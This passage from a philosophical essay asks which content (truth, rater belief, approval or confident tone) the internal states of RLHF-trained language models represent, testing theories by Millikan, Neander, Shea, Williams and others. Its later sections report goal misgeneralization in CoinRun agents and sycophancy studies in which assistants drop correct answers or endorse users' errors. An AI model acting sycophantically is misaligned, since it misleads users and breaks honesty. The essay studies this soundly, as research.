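One could instead drop the causal requirement, as Ganson's objection might encourage. Collier defends a theory on which a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, causally connected or not. The T5(2) cells then represent both a wormlike look and prey. Collier welcomes this, because the look explains how the visual circuit works and the prey explains why it is appropriate for the toad to snap. But the same change would give the tone-tracking state a second content, and rater belief has a better claim than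 truth to be that content, since raters' beliefs explain why the state's influence grew. Relaxing the theory this way would let the state represent something beyond the text, but it would bring back rater belief, the rival to truth that caused trouble for Millikan.

An extended theory would also have to cover wordings that never came up in training. Neander's book adds a condition for new cases. Selection can favour a system for producing states whose similarities mirror those among the things they represent, and a new state gets its content from its place among the others. Mendelovici and Bourget object that this doesn't always settle the content. They imagine a system with five states for different accelerations, only three of which occurred while selection was shaping it. Since Neander allows the similarities to be distorted, several assignments of content to the other two would fit the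 same history. If a state grows stronger as the wording goes from "possibly" to "certainly", the same problem would arise for an unfamiliar phrase in between.

### A confident falsehood

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia with a neat heading, three bullet points and the sentence "The capital is definitely Sydney." Its tone-tracking state is strong as it writes. The first two rows of the table show how Neander's theory, and Millikan's theory without her narrow test, would classify that state, depending on what the raters believe. In the last row, the answer is no longer confident.

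| Case | Neander | Millikan |
|---|---|---|
| Raters think Sydney is the capital | correct | correct |
| Raters know that Canberra is the capital | correct | mistaken |
| Researchers switch the state on during a hesitant answer that raters believe | mistaken | correct |

Under both theories, whether the state is mistaken does not depend on whether the answer is false. In the first row, the state is correct under both, although the model has given the wrong city. A follower of Millikan could try to make truth the content by treating the raters' competence as a background condition, and the state would then be mistaken in the first two rows. Neander's theory offers no similar option, because the state could represent truth only if the truth of the answer triggered it.

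The theories also require different evidence. To test Neander's verdict, researchers could see whether the state weakens when they make the answer hesitant but keep the claim about Sydney, and whether it weakens when they correct the city but keep the original tone. If it also weakens when they remove the heading and bullet points, its content is broader than tone, perhaps that the answer looks polished. Rewriting the answer wouldn't test Millikan's verdict, because that depends on what the raters believed when they chose.

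## Do other theories of learning and success single out one content?

Millikan works out a state's content from what its use requires, and Neander from what triggers it. Fred Dretske looks instead to how a creature learns, David Papineau to what it wants, Nicholas Shea to what it succeeds at and Cameron Buckner to how it corrects its errors. All four theories have trouble assigning truth as the content when a single state leads straight to the model's answer. The case for truth is stronger if one state tracks which answer is true and another tracks whether raters will recognise it.

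### Learning because of what a state indicates

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* describes how learning could turn a state that merely indicates something into one that represents it. In the philosopher Stich's summary, conditioning causally links an internal state to a movement because the state indicates some condition F. Indicating F then becomes the state's function, so the state represents F. For example, if pressing a lever gives a rat food only while a light is on, the internal state that the light causes will come to make the rat press the lever.

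Ratings might similarly give a state influence over a model's answers because of what the state indicates. Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske used "indicates" in two ways, and that both cause problems. The strict reading is that a state indicates F only if F is certain given the state, while the loose reading requires less than certainty. A definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science requires only that the state make F more probable.

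The example of 1,000 preference pairs shows the difference. The table gives the chance that the answer a state favours has each property. For an answer picked at random from a pair, each chance would be 50 per cent.

| What the state tracks | Answer is true | Raters believe it | It sounds more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 90% | 74% |
| Rater belief | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Confident tone | 74% | 80% | 100% |

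On the strict reading, only the figures of 100 per cent count. Each state then represents what one would expect, but this is because the example makes the states perfect. Suppose a more realistic state favours the true answer in 950 of the pairs and the false answer in the other 50. It doesn't strictly indicate truth, so its content must be something it matched every time, perhaps a complicated pattern in the wording. The 50 false answers fit that pattern too, so favouring them doesn't count as a mistake.

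Buckner makes the same complaint about animals. Creatures make mistakes while learning, and people can keep improving at a skill for decades, but strict indication allows misrepresentation only after a creature leaves the environment in which it learned. Slater also concludes, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible.

Ratings raise a further problem for the strict reading. The truth-tracking state indicates truth perfectly, but it gained influence only where raters believed the answer it favoured, so the raters' belief, rather than the truth, got it recruited.

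The loose reading allows for mistakes, but on that reading every figure in the table is high enough to count as indication. Buckner points out that reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how well something correlates with reward, and many properties correlate with it to some degree. Here the reward is being preferred, which correlates most closely with rater belief but also with truth and tone. All three states are therefore about rater belief if content is whatever correlates most closely with reward, but each is about rater belief, truth and tone if any correlation is enough.

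### New routes to the same thing

In 1986 Dretske proposed a stronger condition to solve the distality problem. A creature must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer signs could be the content.

A language model in training seems to meet this condition. Its training data includes questions about capitals in many wordings and languages, in quizzes and within travel plans, and further training could always add more. Once training ends, its weights no longer change, so it can't learn new routes in Dretske's sense, although it may handle a new wording.

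It is less clear where the routes lead. Suppose that later batches of answers have footnotes, some of them invented, and that raters trust any answer with a footnote. Training will tend to link the state to footnotes, because they predict what raters choose. Or suppose that an unusual phrase happens to appear only in true answers, and only on questions that raters get wrong. Training will teach the model to avoid answers with that phrase, because raters reject them. Ratings therefore reward new routes to what raters believe or like, and these lead to the truth only where raters can recognise it.

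Dretske's condition helps to exclude confident tone as the content of a state that learning continues to change, since tone is only one of many cues that can trigger the state, but it doesn't favour truth over approval. The condition may be too demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems to imply that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. He still held that a state needs a history of learning for its content to explain behaviour.

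### What explains the overlap?

Manolo Martínez and Marc Artiga take a different approach to properties that occur together. Martínez suggests that the frog's state represents the natural kind that explains why the prey's look and food value go together, rather than either property itself. The content would then be something like "fly". Artiga combines this idea with Millikan's theory and extends it to representations that aren't about natural kinds.

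The extension matters because true answers are not a natural kind. A true answer about a capital has little in common with a true answer about chemistry except that both are true. But truth could explain why several other properties occur together. The fact that Canberra is the capital helps explain why encyclopaedias list it as the capital, writers state this without hesitation and raters believe it. On this approach, even the state that tracks tone might represent truth, and it would misrepresent the 260 pairs where the false answer sounds more confident.

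This is the best result for truth so far, but common belief could explain the same cluster. Writers who think that Sydney is Australia's capital say so confidently, and raters who have read them agree. Common belief explains both the ordinary pairs and the misled-rater pairs, while truth explains only the ordinary ones. A defender of truth can reply that common belief is usually right because of the facts. That seems correct, but it appeals to an earlier cause, and the proposal doesn't specify how far back in the chain of causes to go.

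### Wanting approval and believing the truth

Papineau's theory might not make truth and approval compete. It starts with desires. In *Teleosemántica e indeterminación*, a paper translated into Spanish, Papineau (1998) takes a purpose to be a selected-effects function. The theory then assigns contents in two steps.

1. A desire's content is the effect that it is the desire's purpose to produce.
2. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it is working with.

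In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants food goes to look in the fridge. The belief behind this action is that there is food in the fridge, because food being there would guarantee that the desire is satisfied.

A model could have something like this structure if one of its states stayed the same across questions and combined with other, changing states to determine each answer. We can call the constant state goal-like and the changing ones belief-like. Perhaps the goal-like state is about approval and the belief-like ones about capital cities. People are often like this. For example, a student may want a good mark, know the date of a battle, and also know that the teacher has the date wrong.

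The division doesn't work if the model has only one belief-like state. Suppose the model's goal is approval, and it writes "Canberra" because the state favours that answer. The misled-rater pairs show that approval isn't guaranteed by Canberra being the capital, but it is guaranteed if the raters believe the answer. So by the second step the state is about what raters believe, even if it picks out the true answer every time.

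The student's case differs because the student has two beliefs. A model that tracks truth as a means to approval also has two belief-like states, one for which answer is true and one for whether raters usually get the question wrong. Only the two together guarantee approval. Papineau recognises that people nearly always act on several beliefs at once. He proposes finding the condition that guarantees success for each set of beliefs, then comparing sets that share a belief to work out what that belief contributes.

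This comparison nearly singles out truth as the content, but one other interpretation fits equally well. With only two possible answers, the state that favours "Canberra" could mean that Sydney is the capital. The other state's meaning must then be reversed too, so that it means raters are right whenever it was supposed to mean they are wrong. The two reversals cancel out, so the beliefs would still guarantee approval if they were true. But on this interpretation, both beliefs were false in all 1,000 pairs and the model succeeded anyway. It seems reasonable to require that the beliefs were true when they led to success in the past, which leaves truth as the content.

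It is also unclear that the goal-like state is about approval. In Papineau's early work, a desire can get its content from the conditions that recently rewarded a person, which suggests that the state is about approval. But a desire has many effects, as when a desire for food leads to movements, then to eating, absorbing nutrients and surviving. In 1998 Papineau tried to choose among these effects using the idea of a specific function, the immediate effect that something produces at the lowest level of analysis where it appears as a single component. Critics doubt that this leaves only one effect.

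A model's goal-like state directly affects the text, and approval comes later, much as absorbing nutrients comes after eating. By this rule, the goal should be to write a certain kind of answer, but that could mean true answers, answers that raters believe or answers that sound confident. If the goal is to write true answers, the belief-like states are about truth even in the simpler model, because only truth guarantees that the goal is met. Uncertainty about the goal therefore makes it uncertain what the belief-like states are about.

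A general objection to Papineau's theory is that true beliefs rarely guarantee success, because success also depends on conditions a person has no beliefs about. In the version of the example with random slips, a rater may press the wrong button however much information the model has about capitals and raters, so no belief guarantees approval. The theory would have to require something weaker than a guarantee.

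Papineau might not have applied the theory to such a model. In one essay, Papineau says that the theory depends on features of belief and desire that many simple biological systems lack, and that without those features it is a moot point whether to speak of representation. Papineau's later *Teleosemantics* defines representations more broadly, as states with the biological function of guiding behaviour in ways appropriate to certain conditions. That definition doesn't require desires, but it leaves open what the behaviour is for.

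### Which outcome counts as success?

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, answers that question with the idea of a task function. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is robust: the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
2. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the organism has systematically stabilised the system's production of the outcome.

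Shea also accepts deliberate design in place of the second condition. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder illustrates robustness because it gets the nuts despite the wind, the collar on the pole and the occasional fall, and it can start again from the ground.

On Shea's theory, a state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state directly explains how the system achieves its task functions. The state in the frog's brain correlates with a pattern of light on the retina and with flies. The light helps explain how the frog catches flies only because it correlates with flies, so its role is indirect. Shea concludes that the state is about something "flyish", and accepts that the theory doesn't settle whether that is a fly or a flying nutritious object. Unlike Neander, Shea doesn't require the state to be sensitive to what it represents.

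To apply this to a language model, we have to decide whether its task is to give accurate answers or to get high ratings. Two of Shea's examples support different answers. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly, so that is the behaviour's function. If a high rating is like the grape, the model's task is to get high ratings. When a rat in a tank of water learns to swim to a submerged platform, the function is to reach the platform, and the unpleasantness of swimming is only the feedback. If ratings are like that feedback, the model's task is to give whatever kind of answer the ratings reward.

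The comparison with the tank still doesn't make that kind of answer true, since raters in the misled-rater pairs rewarded what they believed rather than what was true. Shea is confident that animals that learn to choose the larger of two collections are tracking number, because the experimenters gave rewards according to number. Similar reasoning would support truth as the content if developers scored answers against an atlas. When they use raters' choices instead, it supports whatever those choices depended on.

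Accuracy, however, is the more robust outcome. A model guided by the truth-tracking state gives an accurate answer in all 1,000 pairs but gets a high rating in only 900, because the raters are misled in the other 100. High ratings are still better stabilised than accuracy. Shea treats robustness and stabilisation as matters of degree, so both outcomes could be task functions.

Shea allows task functions to conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres gains a new task function that doesn't help it survive. Getting high ratings could likewise be a genuine task function for a model, even when raters reward falsehoods.

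The choice of task determines the content. Shea suggests looking for the correlation whose strength most affects success. Suppose researchers alter the truth-tracking state so that it favours the false answer in 50 pairs.

| Which 50 pairs they alter | Accurate answers | High ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 900 |
| Pairs with misled raters | 950 | 950 |
| Ordinary pairs | 950 | 850 |

Both alterations weaken the state's correlation with truth by the same amount. If the task is accuracy, they do equal harm, and the state is about truth. If the task is to get high ratings, one helps and the other harms, so the correlation with rater belief matters instead. The result changes again if the model has a separate state that marks the questions raters get wrong. The model then gets high ratings in all 1,000 pairs, and altering its truth-tracking state in any 50 of them reduces the number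 to 950. That state is about truth even if the model's only task is to win approval.

Williams's case for truth in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* depends on a contrast with pretraining, which does not penalise a likely continuation for being false. But in the misled-rater pairs, ratings don't penalise false answers for being false either. Ratings usually favour true answers because they are true, but so does pretraining to some extent, since people often name Canberra as Australia's capital because it is the capital. The clearest remaining difference is that raters asked to judge honesty are trying to pick out true answers, while the people who wrote the pretraining text had many different aims.

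If Shea is right about how to identify success, the way developers evaluate a model can't settle which task it has. In a reply to critics, Shea says that which behaviours count as successes is a question for theorists, and that cognitive scientists are not authorities on it. Developers may report a model's accuracy on one test and how often people prefer its answers on another, but neither figure shows which outcome stabilised the state.

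### Where correction is leading

Dretske, Papineau and Shea all look to a state's past to determine its content, whereas Buckner looks to how learning is likely to change the state. At three, Buckner's daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities give no grounds for calling this a mistake. But because she was likely to learn the difference, Buckner concludes that her representation already meant "cat".

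Buckner's account starts with a state that now indicates some set of features in a certain environment. If the state changes, properly functioning error correction makes it systematically likely to indicate a particular property better, and that property is its content. Buckner means this to cover one kind of content, found in flexible learners, and allows that simpler states can have simpler kinds.

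Buckner's theory requires the learner to detect its own errors. If a child takes a plastic decoy for a duck, she may expect it to quack, and its silence is evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody tells her what a duck is. Buckner excludes learning in which a supervisor provides the right answer, because the supervisor would then be supplying what the theory is meant to explain.

Ratings seem to be outside supervision, so on a strict interpretation of Buckner's theory they can't give a state this kind of content. Pretraining is closer to what Buckner has in mind, since the model's prediction can be checked against the text itself. Correcting the prediction helps the model track whatever best predicts text, which could be the facts about capitals or people's habits of writing about them.

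If we relax the restriction and let raters do the correcting, the direction of the correction depends on why they choose false answers. If they are misled, the truth-tracking state's errors are the 100 pairs in which raters believed the false answer, and removing these errors makes the state track rater belief instead. If raters knowingly prefer flattering falsehoods, correction moves the state towards tracking likely approval. If their errors are random slips, there is no pattern to learn, and a truth-tracking state will on average stay as it is.

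Even with misled raters, the state might not drift away from truth. According to Buckner, a network that learns by prediction has to separate cases that lead to different outcomes, but its limited capacity also forces it to treat cases alike when they lead to the same outcome. One way to handle 100 exceptions without using much capacity might be to keep the truth-tracking state as it is and develop a second state for common misconceptions. Buckner allows for something similar in the child, whose representation of cats might split in two. If the network did this, the truth-tracking state would be stable, and its content would be truth.

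An advantage of Buckner's theory is that experiments can test it. In one, ravens learned to use a peephole to steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later, when they were hiding food and heard another raven, they guarded the food if the peephole was open, even though they could see nobody watching. Buckner takes this as evidence that ravens represent seeing, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze, because they could add the open peephole to the signs that they might be seen.

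A similar experiment on a language model would continue its training on questions where the raters' beliefs differ from the truth, and record which of the two the state moved toward. But the result would depend on who did the rating. Suppose two identical copies of a model are about to be trained further, one by the same raters as before and the other by geographers. On the relaxed version of the theory, their states may already have different contents, although the copies have the same history and would give the same answers. Buckner ties content to a learner's environment and might accept this, but it is odd for whether a chatbot is making a mistake now to depend on which raters its developer hires later.

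In most philosophical examples, the frog never learns to stop snapping at pellets, and Buckner holds that such a frog has no content of this kind. A chatbot whose weights will never change again seems to lack such content too, even if training left it with a state that leads it to name the right capital city every time.

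## Can the intentions of developers and raters settle the content?

Unlike frogs, language models are made for a purpose. A corkscrew that leaves the factory bent is still for opening bottles, because that is what people want it for. If the same is true of models, a developer who wants true answers could make truth the standard for a model's states, even though misled raters sometimes rewarded false answers.

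### Functions that come from deployment

Iwan Williams defends a version of this idea in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a paper for the July 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. His earlier case for truth relied on what training had stabilised. The new proposal replaces training history with what he calls deployment functions, which he defines in two steps:

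1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. If one of its internal states helps it answer by carrying information about which city is a country's capital, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

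On Williams's account, a system's history makes no difference to whether its states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if a network's random starting weights happened to match a finished chatbot's, its states would represent nothing. For Williams, those states would have content as soon as someone started using the network to answer questions.

Leaving out history also avoids two problems that Coelho Mollo raises in an abstract for the same meeting. First, it is unclear whether training a network is the kind of learning that can give its states functions. Second, even if it is, a theory based on training has to show that training favoured a state because of the facts, and not only because of how people represent them. The misled-rater pairs make that hard to show, because the raters' beliefs explain every choice in them. A deployment function avoids this difficulty because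 it doesn't depend on why raters made their choices.

Shea also accepts deliberate design as a source of functions, but only for outcomes that the system produces robustly. Williams doesn't require robustness, so on that view a chatbot that a company deployed to answer factual questions would have that function even if it picked its answers at random, though it would perform it badly.

### Components that no engineer knows about

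A watchmaker puts each wheel into a watch for a reason, but nobody deliberately puts a truth-tracking state into a language model. If a model has such a state, it emerged in training, and the engineers may never find it. According to Williams, Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) argues that the components of such networks have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

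Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that forming them was still the minerals' function, because the Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea and the structures helped it do so. An intention about the whole can give functions to parts that nobody has thought about.

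The example weakens the demand that makers have beliefs about every part, but it doesn't cleanly separate the role of intention from that of history. If Roman builders kept using a mixture because their harbours lasted, then forming the plates was also a selected effect. A better test would be the first batch ever poured, if its makers hit on the mixture by luck. Those who think its minerals already had a function will side with Williams, and those who think the plates only explain why the concrete lasted will side with Hurshman.

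Another difficulty would remain even if Williams were right about the first batch. The minerals help the concrete last by forming plates and by stopping cracks from spreading. Both descriptions fit his definition, much as several descriptions fitted the antelopes' haemoglobin.

The same thing happens with the state that tracks a confident tone. Suppose a company deploys a model to give true answers, and this state alone chooses between the two answers in each of the 1,000 preference pairs. It picks the true answer in 740 of them, compared with about 500 for guessing, so it helps the model give true answers. It could do this by indicating which answer is true or by detecting which one sounds more confident. If its function is to indicate truth, it is mistaken in 260 pairs, but if its function is to detect tone, it is never mistaken. This is the disagreement between Millikan and Neander over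 the frog, and the developers' intentions can't resolve it because they have none about this state.

### What interpretability research needs

Williams argues for deployment functions mainly from the aims of interpretability research, the study of how models work inside. Researchers in this field attribute representations to internal states in order to predict failures, correct them and build models that serve people better. According to Williams, these aims have little to do with a model's history. Researchers want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from those that training stabilised.

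The account works well for the state that tracks rater belief. Without Millikan's narrow test, her theory implies that this state is correct when it favours "Sydney" and the raters believe that Sydney is the capital. If a publisher deploys the model as a reference work, the state helps it give true answers in 900 pairs, and Williams can count the other 100 as errors, as anyone repairing the reference work would want to do. If a polling firm deploys an identical copy to predict what the public thinks, the state can be about public opinion and is then right every time.

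States that only do harm are more of a problem. One example is the earlier model that tracks truth as a means to approval and has a second state marking the questions raters usually get wrong. Raters approve all 1,000 of its answers, but only 900 are true. Without the second state, all 1,000 answers would be true, but raters would approve only 900.

If the developers deployed this model only to tell the truth, the second state never contributes to that purpose, so it has no deployment function and, on this account, represents nothing. Yet someone looking for the cause of the false answers would most want to find this state, and the obvious description of it is that it represents a common misconception. Williams could answer that the company also wants satisfied customers and that the state helps satisfy them. The state would then have content only because of the company's commercial aims,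 and would lose it if the company became more scrupulous. A theory based on training history can more easily explain the state's content, because ratings strengthened the state for predicting the raters' mistakes.

So Williams seems right that a model's purpose determines which of its answers are failures. But to explain and predict those failures, it helps to know what training rewarded.

### What developers ask raters for

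If intentions settle content, developers' instructions to raters are evidence of what that content is. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have. They might extend the developers' judgements to cases the developers have no time to consider. They might provide evidence about matters of fact or about what the community thinks. Or they might have some authority, as a representative sample of the population, to decide how the model should behave.

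The wording of a question often favours one role over the others. The questions in the table are Coyne's, and the last column applies each role to a rater who chooses "Sydney".

| Raters' role | A question that suits it | What a vote for "Sydney" is |
|---|---|---|
| Extending developers' judgements | "Which best fits company policy?" | an error, if the developers would have chosen "Canberra" |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | misleading evidence |
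| Evidence about the community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | good evidence of a common belief |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | a decision about what the model should write |

Developers clearly show that they want truth only when they ask raters about truth. Asking which answer a rater prefers shows much less, since, as Coyne points out, the question needn't be a request for evidence about anything. Asking which answer is more helpful is hardly better, because each rater must decide how far a clear layout and a friendly tone make up for the wrong city. Coyne also finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers collect ratings, so in many cases readers can only guess what the developers intended.

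Coyne recommends that developers ask about each quality separately and treat each in its own way. They could then ask people with the relevant knowledge to rate accuracy and a representative sample to rate offensiveness. This would at least make clear which ratings were supposed to be about truth.

How developers check the ratings is also evidence. Some compare raters' choices with "gold" answers that the developers prepared, and others measure how often raters agree with one another. Only the first check would expose a mistake that all the raters share.

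The ratings may still not do what the developers intend. Coyne notes that judging a factual matter typically requires some credentials, such as first-hand knowledge, testimony or expertise. If a rater lacks them and picks "Sydney", the model receives the same label as it would if the developers had asked which city most people would name.

### When people want different things

So far the developers have had a single purpose, which nobody has disputed. Suppose instead that a developer wants a chatbot to tell the truth, raters reward it for agreeing with the user, and users want reassurance. A teacher tells the chatbot which city they named in class as Australia's capital and asks whether they were right. The parties favour different replies in three cases.

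| What the teacher taught, and now thinks | Developer (truth) | Raters (agreement) | Teacher (reassurance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, but now doubts it | "You were right" | "You were wrong" | "You were right" |
| Sydney, and still believes it | "You were wrong" | "You were right" | "You were right" |
| Sydney, but now doubts it | "You were wrong" | "You were wrong" | "You were right" |

Ratings would strengthen a state that favours whatever the teacher already thinks. If the raters' purpose determines the state's content, the state is correct in all three cases. If the developer's purpose does, it is correct only in the last case. If the teacher's purpose does, it is correct only when the teacher still thinks the answer is Sydney.

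Williams's definition covers people who design, deploy or use a system. Raters don't obviously do any of these, so their liking for agreement confers no deployment function, even though it is what shaped the state. They would count if the developer had given them authority over how the chatbot should behave, as Coyne thinks a company could. The developer and the teacher already count, so the chatbot has two functions, telling the truth and reassuring, and its state can be in error relative to one but not the other.

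One way to choose is to give makers priority over users. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues for something like this by comparing language models with maps and scientific models. If users' intentions were enough to determine what a thing represents, nobody could misuse it. But someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. Alternatively, norms of appropriate use may determine what a thing represents. These norms can come from makers or from an established practice.

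By this standard, one anxious teacher can't change what the chatbot's states are about. Millions of people using it for comfort might, especially if the company advertised it for that, much as children turned a wallpaper cleaner into a toy. The norms also needn't favour truth. Ruyant concludes that a language model as a whole represents a class of "appropriate" texts, which its makers define partly through reward models, and a tactful falsehood could be appropriate in this sense.

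Even the developer may have more than one purpose. A company can sincerely want its chatbot to be truthful and also want people to keep paying for it. These aims may conflict in the case of the teacher who still believes in Sydney, and asking whose intention counts doesn't help, because both intentions belong to the same company.

### Shared words and borrowed meaning

Besides people's purposes, a model could take its content from how people use words. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) argues that a chatbot could share our concepts, although a bare language model can't understand human language because it performs only linguistic tasks. The argument rests on social externalism, the view that what a person's concept is about often depends on how other people use the associated word. In Tyler Burge's example, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false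 because arthritis affects only joints, but it is still about arthritis, even though he only half understands what arthritis is. Butlin treats a chatbot's lack of perception as another kind of incomplete understanding, which needn't prevent it from having a concept.

This would help with the misled raters. When they say that Sydney is the capital, they are mistaken because they mean by "capital" what everyone else means. A model that learned the word from them would be mistaken in the same way, even if no rating had ever penalised the answer. But the argument works only for a state that is tied to a word as a person's concept is. A state that responds to a confident tone has no such tie. A state that helps choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney" might be tied to "capital", "true" or "popular", and the fact that the model shares our language doesn't tell us which.

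Philosophers distinguish between original content, which a state has without anyone interpreting it, and derived content, which something like a map gets from people who already have thoughts. Teleosemantics was developed to explain original content, which is why it began with creatures like frogs, whose states nobody designed or uses. Deployment functions depend on what people want, and wanting something already involves representing it. An account based on these functions isn't circular if some other theory explains human intentions, but it gives a model's states only derived content, like the map's. Coelho Mollo warns that a theory of content for AI systems could turn out so unlike the theories for animals that it falls outside cognitive science, from which interpretability researchers have taken many of their methods.

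Content isn't second-rate just because it is borrowed, since people borrow content too. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* cites Saul Kripke's argument that someone can refer to Einstein even if their only belief about him is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb. Such a speaker relies on other people to connect the name with the man. But the speaker also has their own purpose in using the name, whereas every purpose behind a model's deployment function belongs to someone else.

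The publisher and the polling firm have identical copies of the network, and both copies favour "Sydney" on a question that most people get wrong. The publisher's copy is wrong about Australia, and the polling firm's copy is right about public opinion. Since the networks don't differ, this difference in content can't help explain why either wrote "Sydney". Content based on history isn't visible in the present weights either, but the history explains how the state came to have its influence. Intentions explain this only through the developers' choices of raters, instructions and checks, which are part of the training history.

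## What does training on human ratings reward in practice?

Experiments can help to show whether ratings have favoured truth, belief, approval or a confident tone in actual training runs. Most experiments test a finished model, which shows what the model tends to do. A claim about a state's function also needs evidence of why training strengthened that state. The best way to get this evidence is to change what training rewards, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting models.

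### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained software agents to play the game, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

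The test shows what triggers the agent's internal state, but it doesn't establish that the state was about the end of the level all along. The agent is in the same position as a frog that snaps at a pellet. Followers of Millikan and Neander can both accept the test result and still disagree about what the state represents. A follower of Millikan can say that the state is about where the coin is, because reaching the end earned a reward only if the coin was there, so the state is mistaken when the coin is somewhere else. A follower of Neander can say that the state is about the layout that triggers it, and is correct even then.

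A score on such a test can be mistaken for partial success if it isn't compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

Behaviour can also show clearly what an agent has learned to pursue when its training history leaves this open. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The target in training always had the same colour and shape, so both were rewarded equally, and the preference for colour must have come from how the network learns.

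Different parts of one system can also respond to different things. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest when the character was touching the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor moved the character straight through it in all 114 cases. The actor and the critic were trained on the same rewards, but nobody watching the character run could have discovered what the critic responded to.

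Changing the training was more informative. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents got much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level, and its agent went to the coin wherever it was.

These exceptional levels resemble misled-rater pairs because in both, only one of the two candidates is rewarded. In the example of 1,000 preference pairs, 10 per cent were misled-rater pairs, which might be plenty to teach a model to follow raters' beliefs. Exceptions don't always change what a model learns so quickly, though. In a maze with cheese near one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could be almost anywhere in a fairly large region. A rater's belief is also harder for a model to detect than a coin on a screen.

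### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. After a correct answer, the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised, and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

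The assistants also repeated errors that they could have corrected. They could identify John Donne as the author of the poem "Song", but when a user attributed it to Sylvia Plath, they often discussed it as Plath's. This suggests that the state controlling the reply represented the user's views, or what would please the user, rather than who wrote the poem, though some other state must have carried the information about Donne. The tests don't show that ratings caused this behavior. When Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, two forms of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic at the start, so earlier training had probably contributed.

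The prompt also affects how often a model agrees with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 newer models on 3,298 messages from imaginary users. They counted agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and a profile of somebody else made little difference. Each model's weights and history stayed the same, so this kind of test measures the effect of the prompt along with the effect of training.

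One of their results helps to separate belief from approval. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14.0 per cent from users who seemed open to it. Both kinds of user had made a claim that needed challenging, so openness shouldn't have mattered if the models were simply matching users' beliefs. A state that tracks likely approval would be expected to produce this difference. But the two kinds of message are also worded differently, so a state that responded only to wording could produce it too.

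### What the labels favour

Researchers can get closer to what training reinforces by examining the preference pairs themselves. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset released by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user. They then fitted the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

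where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight that the raters' choices give to that feature. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs that the researchers had held back, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also helped. Suppose agreement and truthfulness each raise an even chance to 56 per cent (a weight of 0.24). An answer that is both more truthful and more agreeable then wins 62 per cent of the time. If one answer is more truthful and the other more agreeable, the two weights cancel and the preference depends on the remaining features.

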